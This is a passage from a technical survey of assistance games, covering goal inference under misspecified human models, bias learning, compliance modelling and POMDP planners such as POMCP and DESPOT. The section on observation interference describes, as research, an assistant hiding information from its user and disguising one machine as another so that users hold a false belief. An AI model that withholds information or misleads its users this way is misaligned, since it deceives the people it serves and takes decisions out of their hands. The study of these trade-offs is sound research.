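An empowerment bonus causes problems when reaching a goal means giving up other options. When the bonus was too large, the Lunar Lander program kept the craft hovering, since a lander in the air can still go anywhere. In the kitchen, an assistant that maximized only empowerment might fetch ingredients but never start cooking, because tomatoes used in soup can no longer go in a sandwich. The 2024 paper gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant should not try to prevent that choice. The designer also has to decide whose empowerment counts, and the paper warns that reversing one sign in the objective would produce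 an assistant that takes power away from its target.

Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. If the assistant has left a block on the human's goal while using goal inference, it would move the block away after switching to empowerment. It would still need to know when to switch. Bobu and colleagues' confidence measure could signal this while the human keeps acting, but in this case the human has stopped beside the block, so the assistant would have to treat a long wait as evidence that it has made a mistake.

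## When the model of human behaviour is wrong

An assistant can include the true goal among those it considers possible and still fail to identify it, because it interprets people's actions using a wrong model of human behaviour. Even a long record of behaviour can then lead it to the wrong goal.

### Options the human never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. An assistant that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

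Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant starts with even odds on whether the shopper wants flashiness or value. It assumes the shopper sees both packs and buys the preferred one 90% of the time. One purchase of the flashy pack raises its belief in flashiness to 90%, and three raise it to 99.9%. But if the shopper sees only the flashy pack, they buy it whether they want flashiness or value, so the belief should have stayed at 50%.

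A person's choice set is the set of options they choose from. The Boltzmann-rational formula divides by a sum over these options, so a wrong choice set changes the probability of every action. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the assistant can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe default. Freedman and colleagues studied the harder case, where the person's choice falls within the assumed set and so doesn't reveal the error.

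Simulated people demonstrated routes across four grids of 400 squares, some covered in lava. The assistant had to infer how much each person minded lava and extra steps, and the true answer was among those it considered. Each person showed the best route in their choice set, but the assistant interpreted it using a different set. The table compares the result with what an assistant using the correct set would have earned, averaged over 24 cases per row. The "best route" is the best one in either set.

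| Could the human choose the best route? | Error in the assistant's set | Average loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves routes out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the error happened to help. The largest loss was 24.7, but the median was zero in every row, so a minority of cases produced the averages.

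The first two rows are symmetric because swapping the human's set with the assistant's turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if both errors are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. This result gives little reassurance in practice because real designers have no reason to make the two errors equally often.

In the last row, the assistant can infer the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person can choose only between two long routes through lava, and takes the one with slightly less. If the assistant's only mistake is to think the person had extra routes to choose from, it still knows they rejected the one with more lava, which is some evidence that they dislike lava. But suppose it also leaves out the rejected route, and the extra routes are shorter with less lava. The person then seems to have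 picked the worst route available, so the assistant concludes that they like long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. This is safer on average, but extra options can also mislead the assistant, as in the peanut example. The same problem appeared in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The assistant's set contained one more route, which avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, and this addition led to a loss of 0.67.

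### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour will be exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model leads to inferring a nearly correct goal. They studied maximum-likelihood inference, which Milli and colleagues had used in their obedience experiments, and measured the model's error by KL divergence.

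In the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour causes a large error in the inferred goal. For any model with continuous actions and any set of observations, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose goal the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this human is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

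For example, suppose the model expects people making soup to choose every setting on a heat dial from 0 to 1 equally often. In reality, about once in a thousand times, they choose a setting within one strip that is a trillionth of the dial's width. That is a billion times more often than the model predicts, but it happens so rarely that the model is still almost right about them. If the assistant does observe a setting inside the strip, however, that setting is a billion times stronger evidence for soup than the model implies.

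Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since their odd habit has to match the exact actions that the assistant saw. Their second result rules this out by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the goal. As the goal's parameters change steadily in one direction, the logarithm of an action's probability may rise to a peak and then fall, but it may not rise again. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should not turn someone who already prefers it towards vanilla. Under this condition,

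E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ],

where θ̃ is the inferred goal, θ* the true one, π* the human's real behaviour and π̃ the model. The average on the right runs over the states that the human visits. The constant c is larger when the probabilities of actions respond more sharply to the goal. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the goal.

The limit falls as the model improves, but the actual error need not fall every time. That is compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a better predictor of teachers' moves did not improve the assistant's inferences. The limit can also be very loose. If people misjudge how the world responds to their actions, and Δ is the largest resulting error in the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

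2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a Δ of only 0.01 gives a limit of 40, which is too high to promise anything useful. Some simple navigation tasks also break the log-concavity condition.

The experimental results were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going the wrong way. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of human behaviour.

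Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the assistant had to infer the position of the landing pad. They also trained an imitation model on flights by ten real people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They mixed this model with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions and used each mixture as the assistant's human model. The assistant inferred the position more accurately as the mixture got closer to the imitation model. This is good evidence against sudden failures between those two models, but a designer improving a model in practice may not move so directly towards an accurate one.

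### Learning a person's habits along with the goal

An assistant can also treat the person's biases as unknown and learn them during the task. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) holds a joint belief over the person's goal θ and a set of biases κ. It gives advice, which the person may reject, and leaves the action to them. A rejection could mean that the advice doesn't suit the person's goal, or that a bias prevents them from seeing its value.

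One task is planning a day trip. Some of the simulated humans have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the human likes museums and, independently, a 50% chance that they have this bias. Without the bias, they accept a museum with probability 0.8 if they like museums and 0.1 if they don't. The assistant suggests a museum two kilometres from the route, which the human refuses, and then one next to the route, which they accept.

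| Observation | Likes museums | Has the bias | Likes museums, if the assistant ignores the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuses the distant museum | 39% | 65% | 18% |
| Accepts the nearby museum | 83% | 78% | 64% |

The nearby museum is a useful test because the bias doesn't affect the human's answer. Once the human accepts the visit, distance becomes a better explanation for the first refusal.

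De Peuter and Kaski assume that the human first thinks of an action h, using a Boltzmann-rational rule, and then compares it with the advice a. The probability of switching to the advice is

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q(a) − Q(h)])),

where Q is the value of each action as the human sees it, biases included. With β₂ = 20, the human switches 73% of the time if the advice seems better by 0.05, but only 2% of the time if it seems worse by 0.2.

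The assistant chooses its advice with a form of MCTS close to POMCP, except that each simulation samples a set of biases as well as a goal. The estimated value of a piece of advice can therefore include the benefit of learning about both from the human's response.

### Advice compared with taking over

The day trip has 100 places to visit, each with its own location, price, visiting time and topics. The human wants to see interesting places without spending too much, and has 12 hours. De Peuter and Kaski ran 75 simulated trips, about half of them with biased humans. They compared advice with no help and with three kinds of automation:

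- one program watched the human plan alone, inferred the goal and then took over;
- one asked which of two trips the human preferred, and then planned alone;
- one planned by itself but could hand control back for a turn when it was unsure.

From the 18th interaction onwards, the advised humans had significantly better trips than any of the others. An assistant that could both advise and edit the trip was ahead from the eighth. After two interactions, it correctly identified whether the human had the bias 95% of the time. Versions that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, fell behind after 11 interactions.

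In the second task, the human manages stocks of three products for 50 steps. The human plans as if demand will equal its average plus κ standard deviations, so a positive κ means optimism and a negative κ means pessimism. The table shows the average reward over 20 runs.

| Help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that can hand back control | 163.1 |
| Watching for ten steps, then taking over | 165.6 |
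| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice, learning the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

Learning the bias helped, but most of the improvement came from giving advice, since an assistant that wrongly assumed there was no bias still achieved about five sixths of it. De Peuter and Kaski found that the differences in how well the methods inferred the goal were too small to explain the advantage of advice. They attribute much of that advantage to the human's ability to reject bad suggestions, whereas a bad automatic change takes effect at once.

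This protection depends on the human recognising bad advice, which the simulated humans usually did. The simulated humans also followed the rule that the assistant used to predict them, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that rule is wrong. They warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could also help an assistant exploit them.

### What the wider belief costs

Each day trip took about ten hours of processor time, or roughly 20 minutes for each of up to 30 pieces of advice. Learning the bias accounted for very little of this, since the version that ignored the bias took slightly longer. The program ran 750,000 simulations for each decision, and predicting the human's choices also took a lot of computation.

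Modelling more biases would take more computation. Ten yes-or-no biases give 1,024 combinations for every goal, and the program had only 1,024 particles for goals and biases together. The assistant may also learn the goal more slowly, because each refusal has more possible explanations.

Other biases are harder to track because they change over time. Someone looking for a lost phone may search a room twice because they have forgotten the first search. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as acting sensibly on faulty memories. The program keeps a set of particles for each of several possible rates of forgetting, and each particle represents one possibility for what the person now remembers.

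An exact calculation takes time proportional to |S|ᵗ · t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. With ten states and five steps, that is 12 million. The corresponding figure for the approximation is 50,000, with ten rates of forgetting and 100 possible memories for each. The designer must also work out in advance how a person with each rate would act. In maze simulations, the program identified the rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to choose between reminding the person of something and telling them what to do.

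### Learning whether a person will comply

A planner can keep its belief small by tracking only whether the person tends to accept help. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) built such a planner for a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Both know the goal, but they make different mistakes about which squares are slippery. The person is right 90% of the time in clear air and 40% in fog, and the robot is right 75% of the time in both. When the person chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or replace it with another, with or without an explanation. The person can then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

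The robot plans with a version of POMCP. Each particle is a beta distribution over the probability that the person will comply, which makes updating simple. If the robot starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely, and the person complies three times and refuses once, its estimate is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%. The robot only needs to predict whether a person will refuse, while De Peuter and Kaski's assistant tries to work out the reason for the refusal.

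In a first study, with usable data from 29 people, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people liked that version least and preferred a robot that blocked a move and explained why. The explanations did not improve the scores.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested the planner with 28 new people and analysed the results for 25. It scored significantly higher than the fixed rule, people trusted it more, and 68% of them ranked it first. The only other system they tested with people was a version of the planner designed to make the team fail. They compared the planner with ordinary POMCP only in simulation, so the study with people does not show how much of the gain came from learning about compliance.

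More recent studies also test planners or their human models against real behaviour. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built helped real players even though its human model was approximate. The study compares assistants rather than kinds of people, so it does not show how quickly the help gets worse as a person's behaviour departs further from the model. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) describes a more direct way to check a simulated user, which is to have real people take the user's role in the same shopping tasks. In a separate study, other people take the assistant's role so that they can be compared with AI models.

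### Why behaviour alone cannot separate biases from goals

All these programs start with a short list of possible biases. Learning everything about how a person makes decisions from their behaviour would be safer, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this is impossible.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Someone who always makes soup might be

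- a rational person who wants soup;
- a perfectly irrational person who hates soup and always does the worst thing for their own goals;
- a person with no preferences who makes soup out of habit.

All three act identically in every situation, so an assistant cannot tell them apart by observing more, even though it should help the first and stop the second. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity when a choice has no later consequences. Changing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves their product, and therefore every probability, unchanged.

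When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The perfectly irrational explanation is barely longer than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation by habit is among the simplest, because it needs only a description of the behaviour.

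A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is longer but do not prove it, and the other results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

An assistant therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which goals are plausible. In De Peuter and Kaski's program, these are that people tend to choose what seems better to them, and that their only systematic errors are the ones on the program's list. These assumptions make the problem solvable, but behaviour alone cannot confirm them. People also make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on who is being irrational.

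### When an assistant hides information

In the work covered so far, the human can usually see everything relevant to the task. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when an assistant that shares the human's goal would hide information in games where both players may see only part of the situation. An action counts as interference if another action would have the same effects and the same reward but give the human more information.

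The assistant often has good reason to reveal information. Suppose it tries to install some software, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a record of the result, the human should not run the experiment and earns 0. If the assistant turns on the error log, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never has to interfere with what the human observes to achieve the best result.

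An assistant that has private information may need to hide some information from the human. In one example, the human chooses from a list of available software versions, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. If only one of four versions is compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other three from the list. A human who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell the human which version to use, without penalty and without being misunderstood.

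The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose it will later have to choose, on the human's behalf, between a machine built for graphics processing and an ordinary one. Only two ordinary machines are available now, and the human's choice between them would reveal only which brand of processor they like. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals whether the human prefers a graphics machine, which is more important to know. Again, this is unnecessary if the human can state the preference. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still judge correctly how likely each possibility is. But most users would not know the policy and would believe something false about the machine.

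Human error gives the assistant another reason to interfere. The human has to choose between two options for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The full manual reveals which is better and by how much, while a summary reveals only which is better. For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, the expected rewards are

- summary: 4 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93;
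- full manual: ½ × 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) + ½ × 7 / (1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 3.86.

The assistant should therefore show the summary. The manual does worse because a human who learns that the better option is worth only 1 chooses it 73% of the time. This disadvantage comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If a real person always takes the option they know is better, both pages are worth 4 and there is no reason to withhold the manual.

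Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products, about which the human and the assistant knew different things. The assistant could hide what the human knew about a product, which stopped the human from choosing it. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself. With more rational humans, hiding too much meant the choice no longer benefited from what they knew. An assistant that greatly underestimates how rational people are could therefore take decisions away from people who would have made them well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell people when they are hiding something and let them override this.

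## Cost and belief representation across the cases

An assistant with a good model of the human can still choose badly if it runs out of time to plan or cannot store its belief accurately. The table compares how the main systems handle both problems.

| System | Possible goals | Belief | Planner | Work per decision | Human tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen helper (Fern and colleagues) | 8 recipes | Exact table | Rollout | 0.01 seconds | 12 students |
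| Cops and Robbers (Macindoe) | A few robbers | Particles | POMCP | 50,000 simulations, 1.4 seconds | Simulated |
| Robot arm (Javdani and colleagues) | 3 objects | Exact table | QMDP | 50 belief updates a second | 10 people grasping, 23 eating |
| Shared kitchen (Malik and colleagues) | 4 recipes | Particles | POMCP with a human who teaches | Up to 30,000 simulations | Simulated, then 12 people in a pilot |
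| Lane changes (Sunberg and Kochenderfer) | Several continuous traits per driver | Weighted particles | POMCPOW | 1 second | Simulated |
| Day-trip adviser (De Peuter and Kaski) | Tastes, budget and a possible bias | 1,024 particles | Tree search close to POMCP | 750,000 simulations, about 20 minutes | Simulated |
| CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | 4 gems | Exact table | QMDP | One value per goal for each action | Prepared problems |
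| AssistanceZero (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses | Network prediction for each block | Tree search with a network | 20 simulations | 16 people |
| REVOIR (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | Anything a sentence can describe | A few weighted sentences | One question ahead | About six candidate messages | Language models playing users |

The number of goals explains little of the difference in computation per decision. The Minecraft assistant has by far the most goals but runs the fewest simulations per decision, because it did most of its computing in training, which used roughly 820 million simulations. The day-trip adviser, by contrast, plans from scratch each time.

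The computation needed to simulate the human often matters more. In Cops and Robbers, POMCP took more than four times as long per move when it assumed a partner who coordinates with the assistant instead of one who takes the shortest route. In REVOIR, a language model has to write every simulated reply. Five interpretations of a request and five candidate questions require 25 replies, and looking two questions ahead would require another 625.

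### How fast a search tree grows

A complete search tree has a branch for each of the assistant's actions and, below each action, a branch for everything the assistant might then observe. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, looking D steps ahead takes about

|A|^D · |Z|^D

nodes, according to Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*. A cop with six actions, whose partner can respond in five visible ways, has 30 continuations after one step, 24 million after five and 590 trillion after ten. Each POMCP simulation adds one node, so 50,000 simulations explore very little of this tree. In Minecraft, where each player has over 20,000 actions, a single step already has about 400 million combinations, although most are invalid at any given moment.

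The number of goals does not appear in this formula, but it affects how much memory and computation the assistant needs to store and update the belief. It can also lengthen the search if the assistant needs many observations to tell the goals apart.

Silver and Veness argue that POMCP's estimates approach the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, because it amounts to ordinary tree search with histories in place of states. The argument applies to problems with discrete observations. It also takes the human model and the starting belief as given, so the estimates can still be wrong if particle depletion has already removed the true goal from the belief.

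The convergence guarantee also doesn't cover how long convergence takes. In the worst case, the time is a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…exp(1)…)). Ye and colleagues built a tiny problem, Bridge Crossing, to show this effect. A person in the dark has to walk ten steps to the end of a bridge. Each step costs 1, except the last, which is free. The person can call for rescue at any time, which costs 20 at the start and 1 more for every step already taken.

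The best plan is to keep walking, for a total discounted cost of 7.4. A program could find it by checking fewer than 177,147 sequences of actions. But POMCP estimated the cost of each new position as if the person would call for rescue there. One step followed by rescue costs about 21, compared with 20 for calling at once, so walking appeared worse. With a second to plan each move, POMCP called for rescue, at a cost of 20. An assistant could make the same error when a series of questions or preparations is useful only once complete.

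### Testing every plan on the same scenarios

DESPOT, the planner Ye and colleagues propose, limits the tree by settling all random events in advance. It draws a fixed number, K, of scenarios, each containing a hidden state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that determine every later random event.

In the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, one scenario might contain the goal "soup" and the numbers 0.35 and 0.90. A human who wants soup reaches for a tomato with probability 0.7, so the program can apply the rule "tomato if the number is below 0.7". The human then takes a tomato for 0.35 and bread for 0.90. With the same numbers and the goal "sandwich", the limit is 0.2 and the human takes bread twice.

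The tree keeps every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario, which reduces its size to about |A|^D · K. With 500 scenarios, the cop's ten-step tree shrinks from 590 trillion nodes to 30 billion. This is still too large, so DESPOT builds only the promising parts. It keeps lower and upper limits on the value of each position and explores where the gap between them matters most. Simulating a simple default rule gives the lower limit, and QMDP's optimistic scores can serve as the upper limit.

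Unlike QMDP, DESPOT looks for a single plan that works across all the scenarios. This plan can choose different actions for two scenarios only after they have produced different observations, so asking a question has value in DESPOT's tree.

Ye and colleagues prove that the number of scenarios needed for a near-optimal plan grows roughly with the size of a good plan, and only logarithmically with the numbers of actions and observations. If a good compact plan exists, a few hundred scenarios can be enough even with millions of states. In the worst case, the number of scenarios needed can still be exponentially large. An assistant that needs a different response for each of a thousand goals has no compact plan, so the result would help it less.

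A plan can also fit the sampled scenarios too closely. In one test, an explorer decides whether to drive to a treasure when each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle. The test is set up so that staying put is best. When a sensor could report only two treasure values, planning with 500 scenarios always led to the right decision. With 50 possible values, the scenarios split into small groups, some of which happened to contain few accidents, and about half of the plans had the explorer drive. Ye and colleagues fix this by penalizing larger plans, which raised the average score from −6.06 to the optimal 0.

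With one second per move, DESPOT scored better than POMCP on all the larger problems. The biggest gap was in Laser Tag, where DESPOT scored −8.5 and POMCP −19.6. In this problem, a robot with a noisy range finder chases a target and can receive about 1.5 million different observations. Part of the gap came from POMCP's default rule, which was weaker because the robot did not know its own position.

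Rare goals remain a problem for any planner that samples goals. A goal with a probability of 1% will be missing from a sample of 50 scenarios about 60% of the time, and from a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time.

### Finding a way through a crowd

In 2015, Bai and colleagues used DESPOT to drive a golf cart among pedestrians. Their planner treated each pedestrian's destination as hidden. It first computed a path, then used tree search only to choose the cart's speed along it. Ye and colleagues report that the planner ran in real time on the vehicle.

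Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, tested whether the search should also control the steering. Their simulated robot has to reach a moving person, such as a doctor walking between rooms, in a square 50 metres wide with up to 200 other people. Each is walking to one of the four corners, and the robot does not know which. It has half a second for each decision.

To stay within this limit, the robot plans around only the six nearest people and uses 50 scenarios. Its belief takes only 24 numbers, four probabilities for each person. The six people have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations of destinations, so the scenarios cover at most about 1% of them. This can be enough because the robot only has to choose its next move well, and it plans again half a second later.

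A planner that controls only speed has four actions: speed up, slow down, keep the same speed or brake suddenly. Adding steering raises the number to ten. Over five steps, this increases the number of action sequences from 1,024 to 100,000, so a search with steering cannot look as far ahead in the same time. It still worked much better than planning speed alone in dense crowds.

| Planner, with 200 people in the square | Reached the target | Reached it without coming too close to anyone |
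|---|---|---|
| Path to the target's present position, search sets the speed | 73% | 44% |
| Path to the target's predicted position, search sets the speed | 96% | 66% |
| Search sets both steering and speed | 98% | 97% |

With 50 people, the planners performed about equally well. In a dense crowd, a robot that can only change speed often has to stop and wait, while one that can steer can go around people. Reducing the number of actions therefore reduces the computation needed for planning but can remove the best plan from the tree. Gupta and colleagues used the same walking model for the simulated people and the planner, and the simulated people never reacted to the robot. Real crowds react, so the percentages may not hold for them.

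### When no observation occurs twice

Gupta and colleagues had to round positions to the nearest two metres before DESPOT could use them. Without rounding, two DESPOT simulations would almost never produce the same observation, which was also POMCP's weakness on the freeway.

POMCPOW lets simulations with slightly different observations share a branch. At each step it works as follows.

1. Simulate the action to get a new hidden state and an observation.
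2. If the action has few branches for the number of times the search has tried it, open a new branch for this observation. The limit might be 10 branches after 100 tries and 100 after 10,000.
3. Otherwise, pick an existing branch, favouring those that simulations have produced most often.
4. Add the new state to the branch as a particle, weighted by how likely that state was to produce the branch's observation.
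5. Draw a state from the branch according to the weights, and continue from there.

Suppose a driver brakes at 1.0 m/s² in one branch. The model predicts 1.2 m/s² for a timid driver and 0.4 m/s² for an aggressive one, with a typical error of 0.3 m/s². If both types were equally likely before, the weights are now 86% for timid and 14% for aggressive.

Rounding observations is simpler than using POMCPOW and sometimes works better. In Light Dark, where each observation is a single number, POMCP with rounded observations scored 61.1 and POMCPOW scored 56.1. In Sub Hunt, each observation has eight sonar readings, so rounding each reading to ten levels would still leave 100 million possible observations. There, POMCP with rounding did no better than QMDP and far worse than POMCPOW.

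The method needs a formula for the probability of each observation, not just a simulator that samples observations. An assistant that updates its belief by Bayes' rule already has this formula, because it is the assistant's model of the human. Language models give less reliable probabilities, so REVOIR uses scores instead.

### What a set of particles guarantees

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tried putting a complete set of weighted particles at every node, and 20 particles per node were enough for good results on all their problems. This method scored 77.4 on Sub Hunt, higher than POMCPOW, but only 21.4 on lane changes, compared with POMCPOW's 30.9. One likely reason for the lower score is that updating a whole set takes longer, which leaves time for fewer simulations.

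Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, explain why such a small set can work. They treat the set of particles as if it were the fully visible state of an ordinary Markov decision process. If the set is large enough, they prove, the value of each action in this simpler problem is very probably close to its value in the original one. Any good planner for ordinary decision processes can then solve the POMDP, at a cost that rises in proportion to the number of particles. With C particles and a horizon of D steps, the probability that the approximation fails is at most about

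C^D · exp(−t · C),

where t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. If t is 0.1 and the assistant looks ten steps ahead, the formula promises nothing at 100 particles, since it gives a number far above 1. At 1,000 particles, it gives less than one in a trillion. The sizes of the state space and the observation space do not appear.

The hidden states can still matter through t, however, a number that depends partly on how unevenly they explain the observations. If most goals fit what the human does moderately well, a modest set of particles is enough. If only one goal in a billion fits, nearly every particle soon has a weight close to zero. This would happen in Minecraft if blueprints were drawn at random from the starting distribution, because almost all of them would contradict the human's first few dozen blocks. The guarantee therefore does not make 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable by itself.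 It also assumes the model is correct, so it does not cover missing goals or a wrong human model.

### Five ways to store a belief

Each kind of belief in the systems above can fail in its own way, and some of these failures are easier to notice than others.

| Belief stored as | What it can express | How it fails | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | Any distribution over a short list | The true goal is not on the list | Every goal makes the human's actions unlikely |
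| Particles | Any distribution over goals the program can sample | The true goal disappears, or was never drawn | Few particles survive, or a few have nearly all the weight |
| Factored probabilities | Huge numbers of combinations | They ignore links between the parts | Some combinations occur more often than predicted |
| Network predictions | Patterns like those in the training data | Confident guesses about unfamiliar goals | Poor predictions of the human's next action |
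| Weighted sentences | Any goal that someone can put into words | The right reading is missing, or appears twice | Every reading gets a low score |

An exact table is the easiest to check, since the program only has to keep the number that Bayes' rule discards. But tables quickly become impractical, because thirty yes-or-no preferences need over a billion entries.

A standard check for particles is to compute 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. This gives roughly the number of particles that still have significant weight. If one of 1,000 particles has 90% of the weight, the result is about 1.2, and the program should draw new particles. The check can't detect that the human's goal was never in the set. If the remaining particles all explain the human's actions equally badly, their weights stay equal and the result stays high.

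Factored probabilities can be misleading even when each one is accurate. Two people walking through a crowd together will almost always have the same destination, but Gupta and colleagues' robot stores separate probabilities for each person's destination, so most of its scenarios would send them to different places. To find such errors, a designer has to compare how often pairs of events occur together with how often the belief predicts they will.

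AssistanceZero's network makes up for many of these missing links, and its prediction of the human's next action could serve as a warning. If the human keeps taking actions to which the network assigned very low probability, the house is probably unlike those in training. Laidlaw and colleagues use the prediction only for planning. The warning could be unreliable, because it would depend on the network's predictions in a situation it wasn't trained on.

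Sentences can describe goals that no designer thought of, but they are the hardest to check. REVOIR keeps only the relative scores of its readings, so scores of 8 and 4 out of 10 give the same weights as 2 and 1, although in the second case neither reading fits. Keeping the raw scores would solve this. Duplicates need a separate check, because if three of five sentences describe the same goal in different words and all five get the same score, that goal receives 60% of the weight instead of a third.

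Programs can also combine these methods. The crowd planner stores factored probabilities, which take little computation to update, and draws scenarios from them when it plans.

### The 63% limit in repeated games

All these methods approximate the best plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows how good an efficient approximation can be in a repeated game. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward.

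Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by assistance regret. They ask what the players would have earned with the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, and subtract what they did earn:

regret = α · (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward earned).

With α = 1, the players have to match the best pair, but there are far too many pairs to try them all. Ten preferences, three human actions and eight responses give 3¹⁰ × 8³ pairs, or about 30 million. The researchers therefore set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and give efficient algorithms whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

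The 63% figure is easiest to explain when the human's action serves only as a signal. A human with k buttons can call for at most k different responses. Each response satisfies some of the preferences, so the players should choose the k responses that together satisfy the most. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

Repeatedly adding the response that satisfies the most uncovered preferences achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so after k choices at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left. This limit is 25% for two buttons, 35% for ten and close to 37%, or 1/e, for many. The algorithms for the general game are more complicated, but they also rely on each addition to the assistant's rule helping less than the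 one before.

The human and the assistant must also learn matching rules without a shared controller. To match the human's rule, the assistant learns a separate response to each human action. Halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand.

These guarantees assume that the human follows the algorithm, that the assistant sees its reward after every round, and that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what the players do. Real people won't follow the algorithm, and most assistants do not see the true reward. If an opponent chooses each preference in response to past play, then with three preferences and two signals, the opponent can hold the players to half of the maximum reward, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least two thirds.

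This hardness has a different cause from the PSPACE-completeness that Fern and Tadepalli proved for a single episode. In their problem, the human's behaviour is known and the goal stays fixed, but planning is hard because it involves a long sequence of moves in which each choice affects what is possible later. In the repeated game, each player makes only one move per round, and only what they have learned carries over. The difficulty there is choosing a good code when neither player's rule is fixed.

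Fixing a human model therefore removes the second difficulty but not the first. Once the human's rule is known, the assistant can quickly compute its best response in a one-move round, but in a long episode it still has to search. The 63% guarantee doesn't extend to long episodes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem, and most of the systems in the first table face such interactions.
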